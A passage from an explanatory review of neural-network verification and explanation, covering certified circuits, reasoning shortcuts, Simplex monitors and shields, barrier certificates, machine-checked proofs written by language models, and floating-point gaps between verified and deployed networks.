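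On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, this took 5.6 seconds per image and left an average of 122 of the 784 pixels fixed. Adding an exact verifier reduced the average to 114 pixels and raised the time to 34 seconds. An earlier method, VeriX+, took 57 seconds and left 160 pixels fixed. However, for one of two traffic-sign networks, the new explanations were slightly larger than the old ones.

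Even 114 pixels are a lot for a person to interpret, and the guarantee is narrow. It covers only images in which those pixels keep their exact values and the free pixels change by at most 5 per cent of the brightness range. Another image of the same digit needs its own explanation if the 114 pixels differ even slightly. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a stronger definition, under which the free features can take any values. But *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes limits on the variation as necessary for meaningful explanations of complex models.

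An abductive explanation is a robustness proof for one image with some pixels held fixed. It doesn't establish that the label is correct or why the fixed pixels matter. If someone computes it on a simpler surrogate model, the proof may not hold for the original network, as Boumazouza and colleagues warn. Extending the proof to the original would require a bound on the difference between the two models.

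### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network's computation using its weights and internal values. Such an explanation can apply to every input at once. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether these explanations make proofs about the network shorter.

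Each of 151 small transformers was trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough for a computer to run them all and find each model's exact accuracy. The average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The weights show how the models find the largest of four numbers. An attention mechanism gives each number an attention weight that grows about 3.4-fold with each step up in size, so the largest number dominates. The model then copies that number to its output. Copying is unreliable only for the very smallest numbers, which are rarely the largest of four.

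A proof here consists of a calculation on the model's weights and an argument that, for any model of this design, the result never exceeds the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They wrote 102 versions, which use the explanation to different degrees. Five of them show the pattern:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
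|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Split the model into three paths | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder estimates of sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Simplify the attention mechanism further | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

Unexplained dimensions are the numbers that someone would still have to read from the model after accepting the explanation. For the first proof, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

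The second proof uses the model's structure to reduce the number of cases. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input. For the input 10, 20, 50, 30, the simpler ones include 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using the full explanation shortens the proof by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

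The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. For example, one matrix in the attention mechanism closely follows a simple pattern, but it is the product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network.

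*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, because a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound. The evidence for this from Gross and colleagues so far concerns models with one layer and one attention head. Their guarantee also covers only average accuracy, so a guarantee of 95.31 per cent still permits errors on almost 790,000 of the possible inputs.

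### Circuits that fit samples and circuits with a bound

Much of mechanistic interpretability looks for circuits, which are parts of a network that seem to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by setting the internal values of the rest of the network to zero or to their averages, then measuring how closely the output still matches the original on sample inputs. Gross and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the part of the attention mechanism that depends on the order of the four numbers. Average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent, so the models evidently don't rely on that part. But they only tested replacing its values with zero, and a proof has to cover every value that could occur.

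A circuit with the rest of the network held constant is a function, so it can serve as E. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a region. Verifiers normally analyse one network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the full network into one with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then bounds the difference between the two outputs. The search for a circuit starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier confirms that the difference stays within δ.

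For comparison, they ran the same search with sample inputs instead of the verifier, and afterwards checked the resulting circuits over the whole region. They did this for 100 batches of images per network:

| Images | Sample-tested circuit: size | Share that passed over the whole region | Certified circuit: size | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
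| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet taxiways | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Size is the average number of neurons for the digits and the average number of convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the others. All certified circuits pass because the search rejects any that fail.

The sample tests showed no problem with the circuits in the second column, but between 53.5 and 90.5 per cent of them failed the check over the surrounding region, so the parts left out of these circuits still mattered there. For the taxiway network, certified circuits had only about one more filter on average, which was enough to raise the share that passed from 9.5 to 100 per cent.

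The certified circuits come from small image networks, and the certificates hold over small neighbourhoods of stored images, as in robustness proofs. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification techniques are still limited for state-of-the-art models. Circuit explanations of large language models therefore rely on interventions and samples, and any figure for how well they fit is measured rather than proved.

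The two-input network shows why a measured fit can't replace a bound on the error. Among explanations of the form x1 plus a constant, x1 + 2/3 has the best average fit on uniformly random inputs. Its root-mean-square error is 0.24, but its largest error is 0.67. The output is 2 whenever x1 = 1, yet someone who mistook 0.24 for the largest error would conclude that the output never exceeds 1.91, because the explanation never exceeds 1.67. The earlier explanation, x1 + 0.5, fits worse on average, but its largest error is 0.5, so it gives a tighter bound on the output.

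More than one circuit can match a network exactly. Hadad and colleagues construct a toy network with six parts and find two circuits, with no parts in common, that each reproduce its output on every input. Either circuit could be used in a proof about the output, but the two give different accounts of how the network produces it.

### Correct answers from wrong concepts

Some developers build readable concepts into the system so that they don't have to explain a network afterwards. A neural network turns an image into named concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and written rules turn the concepts into a decision. Anyone can read the rules and see which concepts led to a decision. But labelling every concept in the training images is expensive, so developers usually train the network only on the correct decisions. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues,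 2025) explains how this can produce reasoning shortcuts, in which a system reaches correct answers through wrong concepts.

Consider pairs of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The rule is XOR, which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True digits | Correct answer | Digits the network reports | Answer from the rule |
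|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The inverted network gets every concept wrong but still gives the right answer for every possible pair, so more training data of the same kind would not help.

The number of shortcuts depends on the network's design. If the network reads both digits together, it can report either of two pairs for each of the four true pairs and still get the right answer, so there are 2^4 = 16 ways to solve the task, 15 of which misread the digits. If it reads each digit separately and in the same way, only the correct reading and the complete inversion remain. With three digits, inverting them all changes the answer, so separate reading leaves no shortcut, as *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) confirms. With four digits, inverting them all gives the right answer again.

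Trained networks do take these shortcuts. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) report that all 20 networks they trained on the two-digit task learned to answer correctly, but 11 had inverted the digits. For XOR with four digits, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports that every model tested had high accuracy on the answers but 50 per cent accuracy on the concepts.

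Marconato and colleagues note that shortcuts do no harm if a system only has to give correct answers on the task it was trained for. They become dangerous when developers reuse the concepts for another task. For example, a car that must stop for both pedestrians and red lights will still stop in all the right places if its network mistakes each for the other. But if an ambulance uses the same network, with rules that allow it to cross red lights in an emergency, it will then stop at red lights and drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

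A shortcut can also change what a proof establishes. A verifier might prove that the car stops whenever the network detects a pedestrian, using the network's own concept to define "pedestrian". Because this network's concept tracks red lights, the theorem would be true but would show only that the car stops when the network detects a red light.

### Finding and removing shortcuts

Shortcuts arise when a rule gives the same answer for several combinations of concepts. For two concepts a and b that are each 0 or 1, the rule 2a + b gives a different answer for each combination, so correct answers require correct concepts. The rule "a or b" gives 1 for three of the four combinations, so a component can confuse those three and still answer correctly. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind and shows that a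 task can be free of them only if swapping two concept values never turns one valid reading into another. Two-digit XOR fails this condition because reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 leaves the answers unchanged. A task that meets the condition may still have other shortcuts.

More varied training examples can prevent a network from misreading digits while still getting the right answers. If the only examples are the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, and still get both right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 forces it to read all four digits correctly. For two-digit XOR, more examples can't help, because reading 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 gives the right answer for all four possible pairs.

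Other remedies bring in information beyond the answers:

| Remedy | What it can achieve | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts in some training images | Penalises wrong concepts directly | Expensive; a flexible network may still misread combinations without labels |
| Add rules | Stating that red and green lights exclude each other helps to separate red lights from pedestrians | Some tasks, such as addition, have no sensible rule to add |
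| Require the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts | Stops it from reading two different digits as the same one | Inverting the digits loses no information, so XOR keeps its shortcut |
| Give one labelled example of each concept | Breaks the tie between the correct and inverted readings | Other images must resemble the example closely enough |

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) belongs to the last group and builds the concepts around prototypes to avoid shortcuts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) likewise uses a single labelled image per digit to fix what each concept looks like.

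If developers can't remove a shortcut, they can at least make the system's probabilities reflect its uncertainty about the concepts. A network that gives independent probabilities for the two XOR digits can't do this and still solve the task. To express complete uncertainty, it would have to assign 0.5 to each value of each digit, which gives all four pairs a probability of 0.25 and makes both answers equally likely. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore trained a network that assigns probabilities to whole pairs. For two different digits, it learned to assign 0.5 each to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which made the answer certain while leaving the concepts uncertain.

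A simpler check is to train several networks and compare their concepts. If the concepts differ, the answers alone do not determine them. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if each network is as likely to invert the digits as to read them correctly, three networks will agree in a quarter of cases, and all three will be wrong in half of those.

### From an explained part to a trustworthy whole

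The RAIL principles of Chiatti and colleagues (reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning) place explanation under interfacing, a separate dimension from assurances. The assurance dimension concerns how well a system's requirements are supported. It ranges from neural components trained without any requirements, which need outside validation, to components whose architecture guarantees the requirement. Between them are systems that use requirements as constraints during training, block forbidden outputs, or are verified after training. Chiatti and colleagues consider assurances the most challenging dimension for industrial systems. They describe their own treatment as only qualitative, so the scale has no measurable levels yet.

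A system can do well on one dimension and badly on the other. The inverted XOR network has readable concepts, and its answers always follow from its rule, yet its explanations are false. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs, cannot explain why it proposes a lemma, but the theorem prover Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs.

An argument that an explained part makes the whole system trustworthy therefore needs more than the explanation. It has four premises:

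1. The explanation describes the component to within a known error on every input in D.
2. Allowing for that error, the explained behaviour meets the component's requirement.
3. The component's inputs stay in D and mean what the explanation assumes they mean.
4. If the component meets its requirement, the whole system behaves as it should.

For the crosswind car, the network check establishes the first premise, and the system proof establishes the others, assuming the wind and the sensor error stay within their limits.

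One objection to the first premise is that explanations are often unfaithful, and the sample-tested circuits of Hadad and colleagues are good evidence of this. An approximate explanation can still lead engineers to a fault. They can run the actual network on a suspicious input, and a bad output confirms the fault regardless of the explanation's quality. This is a good reason to study explanations, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the part of the network that an approximate explanation omits may contain a fault even if engineers find none in the explanation.

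The second premise is easy to overlook because people tend to associate understanding with safety. A controller that always steers right would drive the car off the road, even though it can be explained completely and exactly.

The third premise may fail if the component's inputs are unexplained. In the driving system, the rule about pedestrians and red lights is clear, but the network that supplies its inputs may have mistaken one for the other. If the explanation is extended to that network, the same problem arises for its camera images, for which nobody has a specification.

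A better reply is for developers to label a sample of images and build a confusion matrix for the concepts. A handful of labelled digits would reveal the inverted XOR digits, which tests of the final answers cannot do. Readable concepts help here because they give testers an intermediate result to check. As with TaxiNet, the result is statistical and holds only for the conditions in the sample.

The fourth premise depends on the rest of the system, so no explanation of the component can establish it. Even if the crosswind network computed −2s' + s exactly, the car could leave the road if the wind shifted by 2.5 at each step.

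## Checking outputs instead of the component that produced them

A system can be safe even if nobody has verified or explained its network, provided that a simpler program checks each output before anything acts on it. The crosswind car's steering commands must be within 1.25 of −2s' + s, and Marabou proved that the trained network's commands always are. The car's software could instead calculate −2s' + s at every step and use that value whenever the network's command is too far from it. The network and this check together satisfy ψ whatever the network outputs, so the system proof covers them without Marabou.

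Safety then no longer depends on the network, which only has to improve some other aspect of the car's driving. If both readings are 0.5, the formula gives −0.5, but the check also accepts 0. A network could therefore learn to steer less and give a smoother ride. The check doesn't guarantee a smooth ride, however. If the network always output 100, the check would reject every command and the formula would steer the car at every step.

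An argument of this kind has four premises:

1. A program can decide, for each output, whether it has the required property.
2. The checking program is correct.
3. The program receives accurate information about everything the property depends on.
4. When the program rejects an output, a safe alternative still exists.

The crosswind car meets them easily because the check takes a line or two of arithmetic, its inputs are the two readings, and the formula always supplies an alternative.

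Many tasks are easier to check than to perform. A program can quickly test a proposed solution to a 3-SAT problem, no matter how a network found it, but it can't quickly test the answer "no solution exists". Perception outputs are even harder to check, because a program that could tell whether the label "no pedestrian" is correct would make the network unnecessary.

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) illustrates the approach with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a simple, slow program, bubble sort, but not a faster one. They run the fast program first and pass its result to bubble sort. If 1,000 items are already in order, bubble sort confirms this with 999 comparisons. Otherwise, it sorts them, which takes up to 499,500 comparisons. The final list is always in order, but it may contain the wrong items. If the fast program turned 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 2, bubble sort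 would not detect the error, because it never receives the original list.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha applies the same idea to machines and calls it the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the machine in normal operation, a simple verified controller is the fallback, and a monitor switches between them.

The monitor can't just wait for an unsafe state, since by then it would be too late to act. It uses a smaller set R of recoverable states, all of them safe, which the machine never leaves while the fallback controls it. At each step:

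1. The complex controller outputs a command.
2. The monitor calculates every state that this command could lead to before the fallback could take effect.
3. If all those states lie in R, the machine carries out the command.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes control.

If the machine starts in R, it stays there, because accepted commands lead only to states in R and the fallback keeps it in R. The proof requires no assumptions about the complex controller, so developers can use a neural network and retrain it without changing the proof. They still have to trust the fallback, the monitor, the model that predicts the next states, and the measurement of the current state.

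Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models (large networks trained on broad data). In their design, formal verification supplies the monitors and safety constraints, while testing supplies the known failure modes and helps set the switching thresholds. If a threshold comes only from tests, that part of the argument is statistical, even if someone has proved the fallback correct.

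### When the fallback has to take over

Suppose a network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), and the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The braking distance is

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow. The fallback therefore has to take over while the obstacle is at least 50 metres away.

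Now suppose that perception overestimates the distance by 10 metres. The estimate falls to 50 metres when the obstacle is only 40 metres away. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes respond and has 30 metres left, so it hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour.

The monitor and the fallback both worked exactly as specified, but the monitor acted on a false distance.

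Other departures from the example also move the threshold. Each row below changes one thing:

| Change | Distance at which the fallback must take over |
|---|---|
| None | 50 m |
| The monitor runs only every 0.1 seconds | 52 m |
| The network accelerates at 2 m/s² until the brakes respond | 54.4 m |
| The distance estimate may be up to 10 m too high | 60 m |
| A wet road halves the braking | 90 m |

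Adding 10 metres to the threshold allows for the perception error, but someone must first show that the error never exceeds 10 metres. If calibration runs support that bound in 95 per cent of drives, the guarantee against a collision covers only 95 per cent of drives. The monitor and the fallback have to be active in the calibration runs because they are part of the controller.

A separate sensor also helps, because if the monitor uses the same distance estimate as the driving network, a single error can affect both. If the monitor also had a radar estimate, it could act on the shorter of the two. It would then brake too late only if both estimates were too long, but it would brake unnecessarily whenever either was too short.

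Braking is a safe fallback only if the traffic behind can also stop. The TaxiNet monitor can abort because an aircraft on a taxiway can stop, but an aircraft in the air needs a fallback that keeps it flying.

### Shielding

Simplex relies on one fallback controller, so its monitor must reject any command that controller could not recover from, even if another controller could. Shielding instead calculates which actions leave at least one safe course open. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

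The calculation needs a model of the system with a limited number of states:

1. Start with every state that is not itself a failure.
2. Remove each state in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until no further state drops out.
4. In each remaining state, permit only actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall. It has d free cells ahead of it and a speed v from 0 to 3. At each step it slows down by 1, keeps its speed or speeds up by 1, and then moves forward by its new speed. It crashes if it moves more than d cells.

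The first round removes three states: d = 0 with v = 2, d = 0 with v = 3, and d = 1 with v = 3. In each of them, the robot crashes at the next step even if it slows down. The second round removes d = 2 with v = 3. From there, slowing down avoids a crash at the next step but leaves the robot next to the wall at speed 2, a state the first round removed. The procedure removes no other states. With four free cells and a speed of 2, the shield therefore lets the robot slow down or keep its speed, but not speed up.

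The shield can give the learning program a list of permitted actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace a forbidden choice. Both methods protect the robot even at the start of training, when its actions are close to random.

The guarantee depends on the model. If the floor is slippery and the robot sometimes fails to slow down, it can crash from a state that the shield accepts. The shield also needs the true values of d and v. Scarbro and Mangal's taxiing shield had only a network's estimates, and many of its simulated runs failed or got stuck.

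### Certificates that a solver checks in advance

A monitor has to decide while the machine is moving. For some tasks, a network can instead produce a certificate, an object showing that a system has some property. A solver can check the certificate before anyone uses the system. Rejection is then harmless, because the developers can try another certificate.

A barrier function is a certificate that a system never reaches an unsafe state. Suppose the system moves from state x to state F(x, u), where u stands for whatever the designers cannot predict. A function B is a barrier if

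- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(F(x, u)) ≤ 0 for every possible u.

The system starts where B is at most zero and can never leave that region, which contains no unsafe state.

In a simplified dosing problem, let x be the amount of a drug in the blood. Half of it disappears between doses, and each dose adds an amount u between 0 and 1, so the next amount is x/2 + u. Treatment starts with x at most 1, and anything above 3 is unsafe. The function B(x) = x − 2 meets the conditions. B is at most −1 at the start and above 1 in every unsafe state. If x is at most 2, the next amount is at most 1 + 1 = 2.

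A network might instead output B(x) = x − 1.5, which a solver would reject because a dose of 1 at x = 1.5 raises the amount to 1.75, where this B is positive. The dosing is just as safe as before, so a rejected certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

A Lyapunov function is a certificate of stability. It is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and its value decreases at every step until the system reaches the target. Under standard continuity conditions, the system then approaches the target. If dosing stops, the amount x of the drug halves at each step, and V(x) = x shows that the amount approaches zero.

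Such functions are easy to find for one variable, but much harder to find for a robot with a dozen. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a controller together with a network that serves as V. A solver searched for states that violated the conditions, and the training program added them to its examples. The solver is essential because training only makes the conditions hold at sampled states.

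If the solver accepts a certificate, the modelled system has the stated property. This doesn't guarantee that the network that produced the certificate will produce a valid one for the next system. If B or V is itself a network, or if F contains a neural controller, the solver has to analyse that network, which is neural network verification with the same limits on size.

### Proofs written by language models

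A formal proof is a more general kind of certificate. In theorem provers such as Lean and Rocq, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed rules, so a language model can write the proof without anyone having to trust the model.

People still have to check which statement was proved. The Ethereum Foundation explains that a separate part of Lean translates the readable text into the kernel's language. A bug in that translation can lead the kernel to verify a valid proof of a statement other than the intended one, though it cannot make the kernel accept a contradiction.

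The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an ambitious example of this approach. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

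They ran several independent checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an exported copy that contained no executable code, so nothing malicious in the source files could interfere. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that the five central theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, which matters because a kernel will also accept a proof that assumes its own conclusion as an extra axiom. The mathematician Daniel Litt remarked that no human yet understands the proof. The check doesn't require anyone to understand it, but it establishes nothing about Claude's next proof, which would have to be checked separately.

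A proof checker is itself a program and may contain bugs. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker that runs inside the Linux kernel and uses certificates supplied with small user programs to decide whether they are safe to run there. Keel's developers proved it sound, then ran it alongside a rival checker on about 64 million deliberately altered certificates. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. In the rival, the same tests found five numbered bugs, as well as inputs that could halt the whole machine under some settings. The tests check an assumption behind Keel's soundness proof, that the compiled program's behavior matches the mathematical description of its source code, but they don't strengthen the proof itself.

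AI agents now write machine-checked proofs for whole programs. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) presents a small JavaScript engine with a Lean proof that its machine code does not crash on any input, within a model of a Linux process. Agents guided by one researcher wrote about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean in four weeks. They also wrote the paper, but a proof checker cannot verify its prose.

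The remaining human work is mostly deciding what to prove. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents wrote proofs about part of a data-compression library over 1,595 sessions. People controlled the specifications and models, and Rocq checked the results. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) divide the work similarly in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. Conventional tools translate cryptographic code into Lean, existing libraries supply the mathematical definitions the code should match, and AI systems write the proofs. Lean's kernel checks those proofs, but not whether the translation preserved the meaning of the code.

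### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

In the largest project of this kind so far, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes this work, done with the formal verification company Theorem.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Each library already had small test programs for fuzzing. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the verification project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. The number of possible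 inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

The published figures for the size of the proofs measure different things. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a total of 180 million lines. OpenNET gives the same total, and also reports about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* counts 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. The total therefore averages about 750,000 lines per entry point, which is consistent with OpenNET's figure for one binary.

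Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning or read 180 million lines. The guarantee still depends on several other things:

- Rocq's own checker;
- the specifications, which Claude derived from the existing tests, according to РБК-Украина;
- the mathematical model of the RISC-V processor, for which the team compiled the libraries;
- the model of the Linux environment in which the programs run.

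The proofs cover only programs that run a single thread and contain all their code in one file. They don't cover faulty hardware.

Looking for proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. РБК-Украина describes an image decoder bug that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

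Most of these theorems concern crashes and memory errors, so a library could satisfy them and still return wrong results. Claude proved stronger properties for some programs. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows the semantics of CPython, the language's main implementation.

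A proof can use only a written version of those semantics, so the team also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases. The proof therefore establishes agreement only with the written semantics, and the evidence for agreement with the Python that people actually use comes from these tests.

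### Correct form and correct content

When no written rules define a correct answer, a checker may be able to test only the answer's form. *Forethought*, whose "verification" combines contract checks with measured performance, explicitly distinguishes an answer's form from its correctness. It turns a user's request into a series of calls to software tools. Five small language models make the judgments that are hard to write as rules, such as splitting a request into tasks or choosing a tool. Ordinary code does the rest and checks each output against a contract.

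A contract on a model's output might require valid JSON (a standard data format) or that any name the model extracts appears in the user's text. If an output breaks its contract, the system tries again, uses an alternative or stops. Ordinary code can guarantee some properties, for example that the system never calls a tool without a required value.

In one example from the paper, the user has moved a report into an archive folder and asks the system to search the report for any mention of revenue. The correct calls open the folder and search the file for "revenue". If a model chose "report" as the search term instead, the word would pass all the checks, because it is valid text, appears in the request, and fills the tool's last empty field. The system would then carry out the wrong search.

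Some contracts concern meaning, such as the requirement that the tasks together cover everything the user asked for. Ordinary code usually can't check these. For some conditions, *Forethought* allows a small language model to decide by comparing a score with a threshold. The checker is then itself a neural component, and developers have to measure its errors as they would for any other.

Checks on form can still improve results considerably. The developers compared the full system with a version that had no contracts, prerequisite checks or recovery procedures, and with the base language model alone. The figures are average accuracy on three benchmarks:

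| Base model | Full system | Without checks and recovery | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 39.1% | 59.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4% | 66.4% | 63.1% |

With GPT-OSS-120B, splitting the task into unchecked steps gave worse results than not splitting it, because errors passed unnoticed from one step to the next. The figures come from single runs and don't separate the effect of the contracts from that of the recovery procedures.

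On held-out test examples, the five small models gave exactly the expected output in 92.5 per cent of cases on average. The developers have not measured how many of the wrong outputs would satisfy their contracts, so users cannot know how far to trust a passed check. The contracts also cover only the intermediate steps, and the base model may ignore those steps when it writes the final answer.

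## Where a valid proof may not cover the running system

The theorem about the crosswind car describes numbers that follow fixed rules, while a real car has a processor, a sensor and tyres. Five further premises connect the two, and each can be false even if every step of the proof is correct:

| Premise | What it requires of the crosswind car |
|---|---|
| The network that runs is the network analysed | The car's processor gives the outputs that Marabou's analysis describes |
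| The tools are correct | No bug in Marabou or the Vehicle compiler affects the result |
| The parts agree on what they exchange | The software converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8 before calling the network |
| The model of the world is adequate | The wind, the sensor and the car's movement stay within what the model allows |
| The property expresses what people meant | A car that satisfies the theorem really is on the road |

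### Rounding and the order of additions

Verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Processors usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so beyond 2^24 (16,777,216) it can represent only every second whole number, and 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and has room for the extra 1. The same sum therefore has two answers:

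2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0 in single precision
2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 1 in double precision

The order of additions and subtractions also matters. In single precision, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 equals 1, but 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 because 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. A network adds up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the device handles together. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

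*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that correct bounds on the exact network need not contain the deployed network's output. Suppose a verifier adds 2^24, −2^24 and 1 in single precision, rounding its lower bound down and its upper bound up. If it computes 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 from left to right, it never has to round, and both bounds are 1. A device that starts with 2^24 + 1 rounds that sum to 2^24 and then outputs 0, which is outside the bounds. If the verifier follows the device's order, its bounds on the first sum are 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, so its final bounds are 0 and 2, which contain both the exact answer of 1 and the device's output of 0.

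Interval bounds are reliable for a deployed network if its device always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find one that gives the extreme results. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't always produce such an order, and the paper conjectures that finding one is NP-hard. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the device still rounds. The researchers also built networks whose behaviour depended on the device's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested wrongly certified some of them.

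Rounding is only part of what Cordeiro and colleagues call the implementation gap. Verifiers usually analyse a translation of the network into a file format called ONNX, and most publications assume without proof that the result applies to the original network. ONNX doesn't fix the order of operations. The program that runs the network may also merge layers or switch between convolution algorithms to save time. If developers store the weights as 8-bit integers, the device runs a network with different parameters from the one they trained.

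A margin in the property can allow for small differences between the verified network and its implementation, provided someone proves a bound on them. For example, if the implementation provably changes the crosswind network's output by at most 0.001 and Marabou verifies a deviation below 1.249, the deployed network's deviation stays below the 1.25 that the system proof needs.

### Counterexamples on the boundary

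The organisers of VNN-COMP face the same problem when a tool submits a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. The small network with two inputs between −1 and 1 has a maximum output of exactly 2, so the property y ≤ 2 is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could still submit x1 = 1.00005 and x2 = 0, which give y = 2.0001. The organisers would have had to accept this counterexample, although another tool could correctly prove the property.

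Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the inputs changes the problem, because it enlarges the region that the property covers. The 2026 rule therefore allows no tolerance there, and treats a small shortfall in the output as a separate case:

| What the organisers find when they run the network | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The input lies outside the permitted region | The counterexample is invalid |
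| The input is permitted and the output violates the property | The counterexample counts, and tools that reported "holds" lose points |
| The input is permitted and the output is within 0.0001 of a violation | The counterexample earns full points, but tools that reported "holds" lose nothing |

In the last case, two tools can give opposite answers and both get full points. The organisers run every counterexample with the same version of one program, so anyone can reproduce their decision, but it applies only to that program on that hardware. If the exact output and the limit are both 2, one implementation might compute 1.9999999 and another 2.0000002. The property then holds for one and fails for the other, so no single verdict is right for both. Exact arithmetic gives a single answer, but neither implementation uses it.

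### Certificates that allow for rounding

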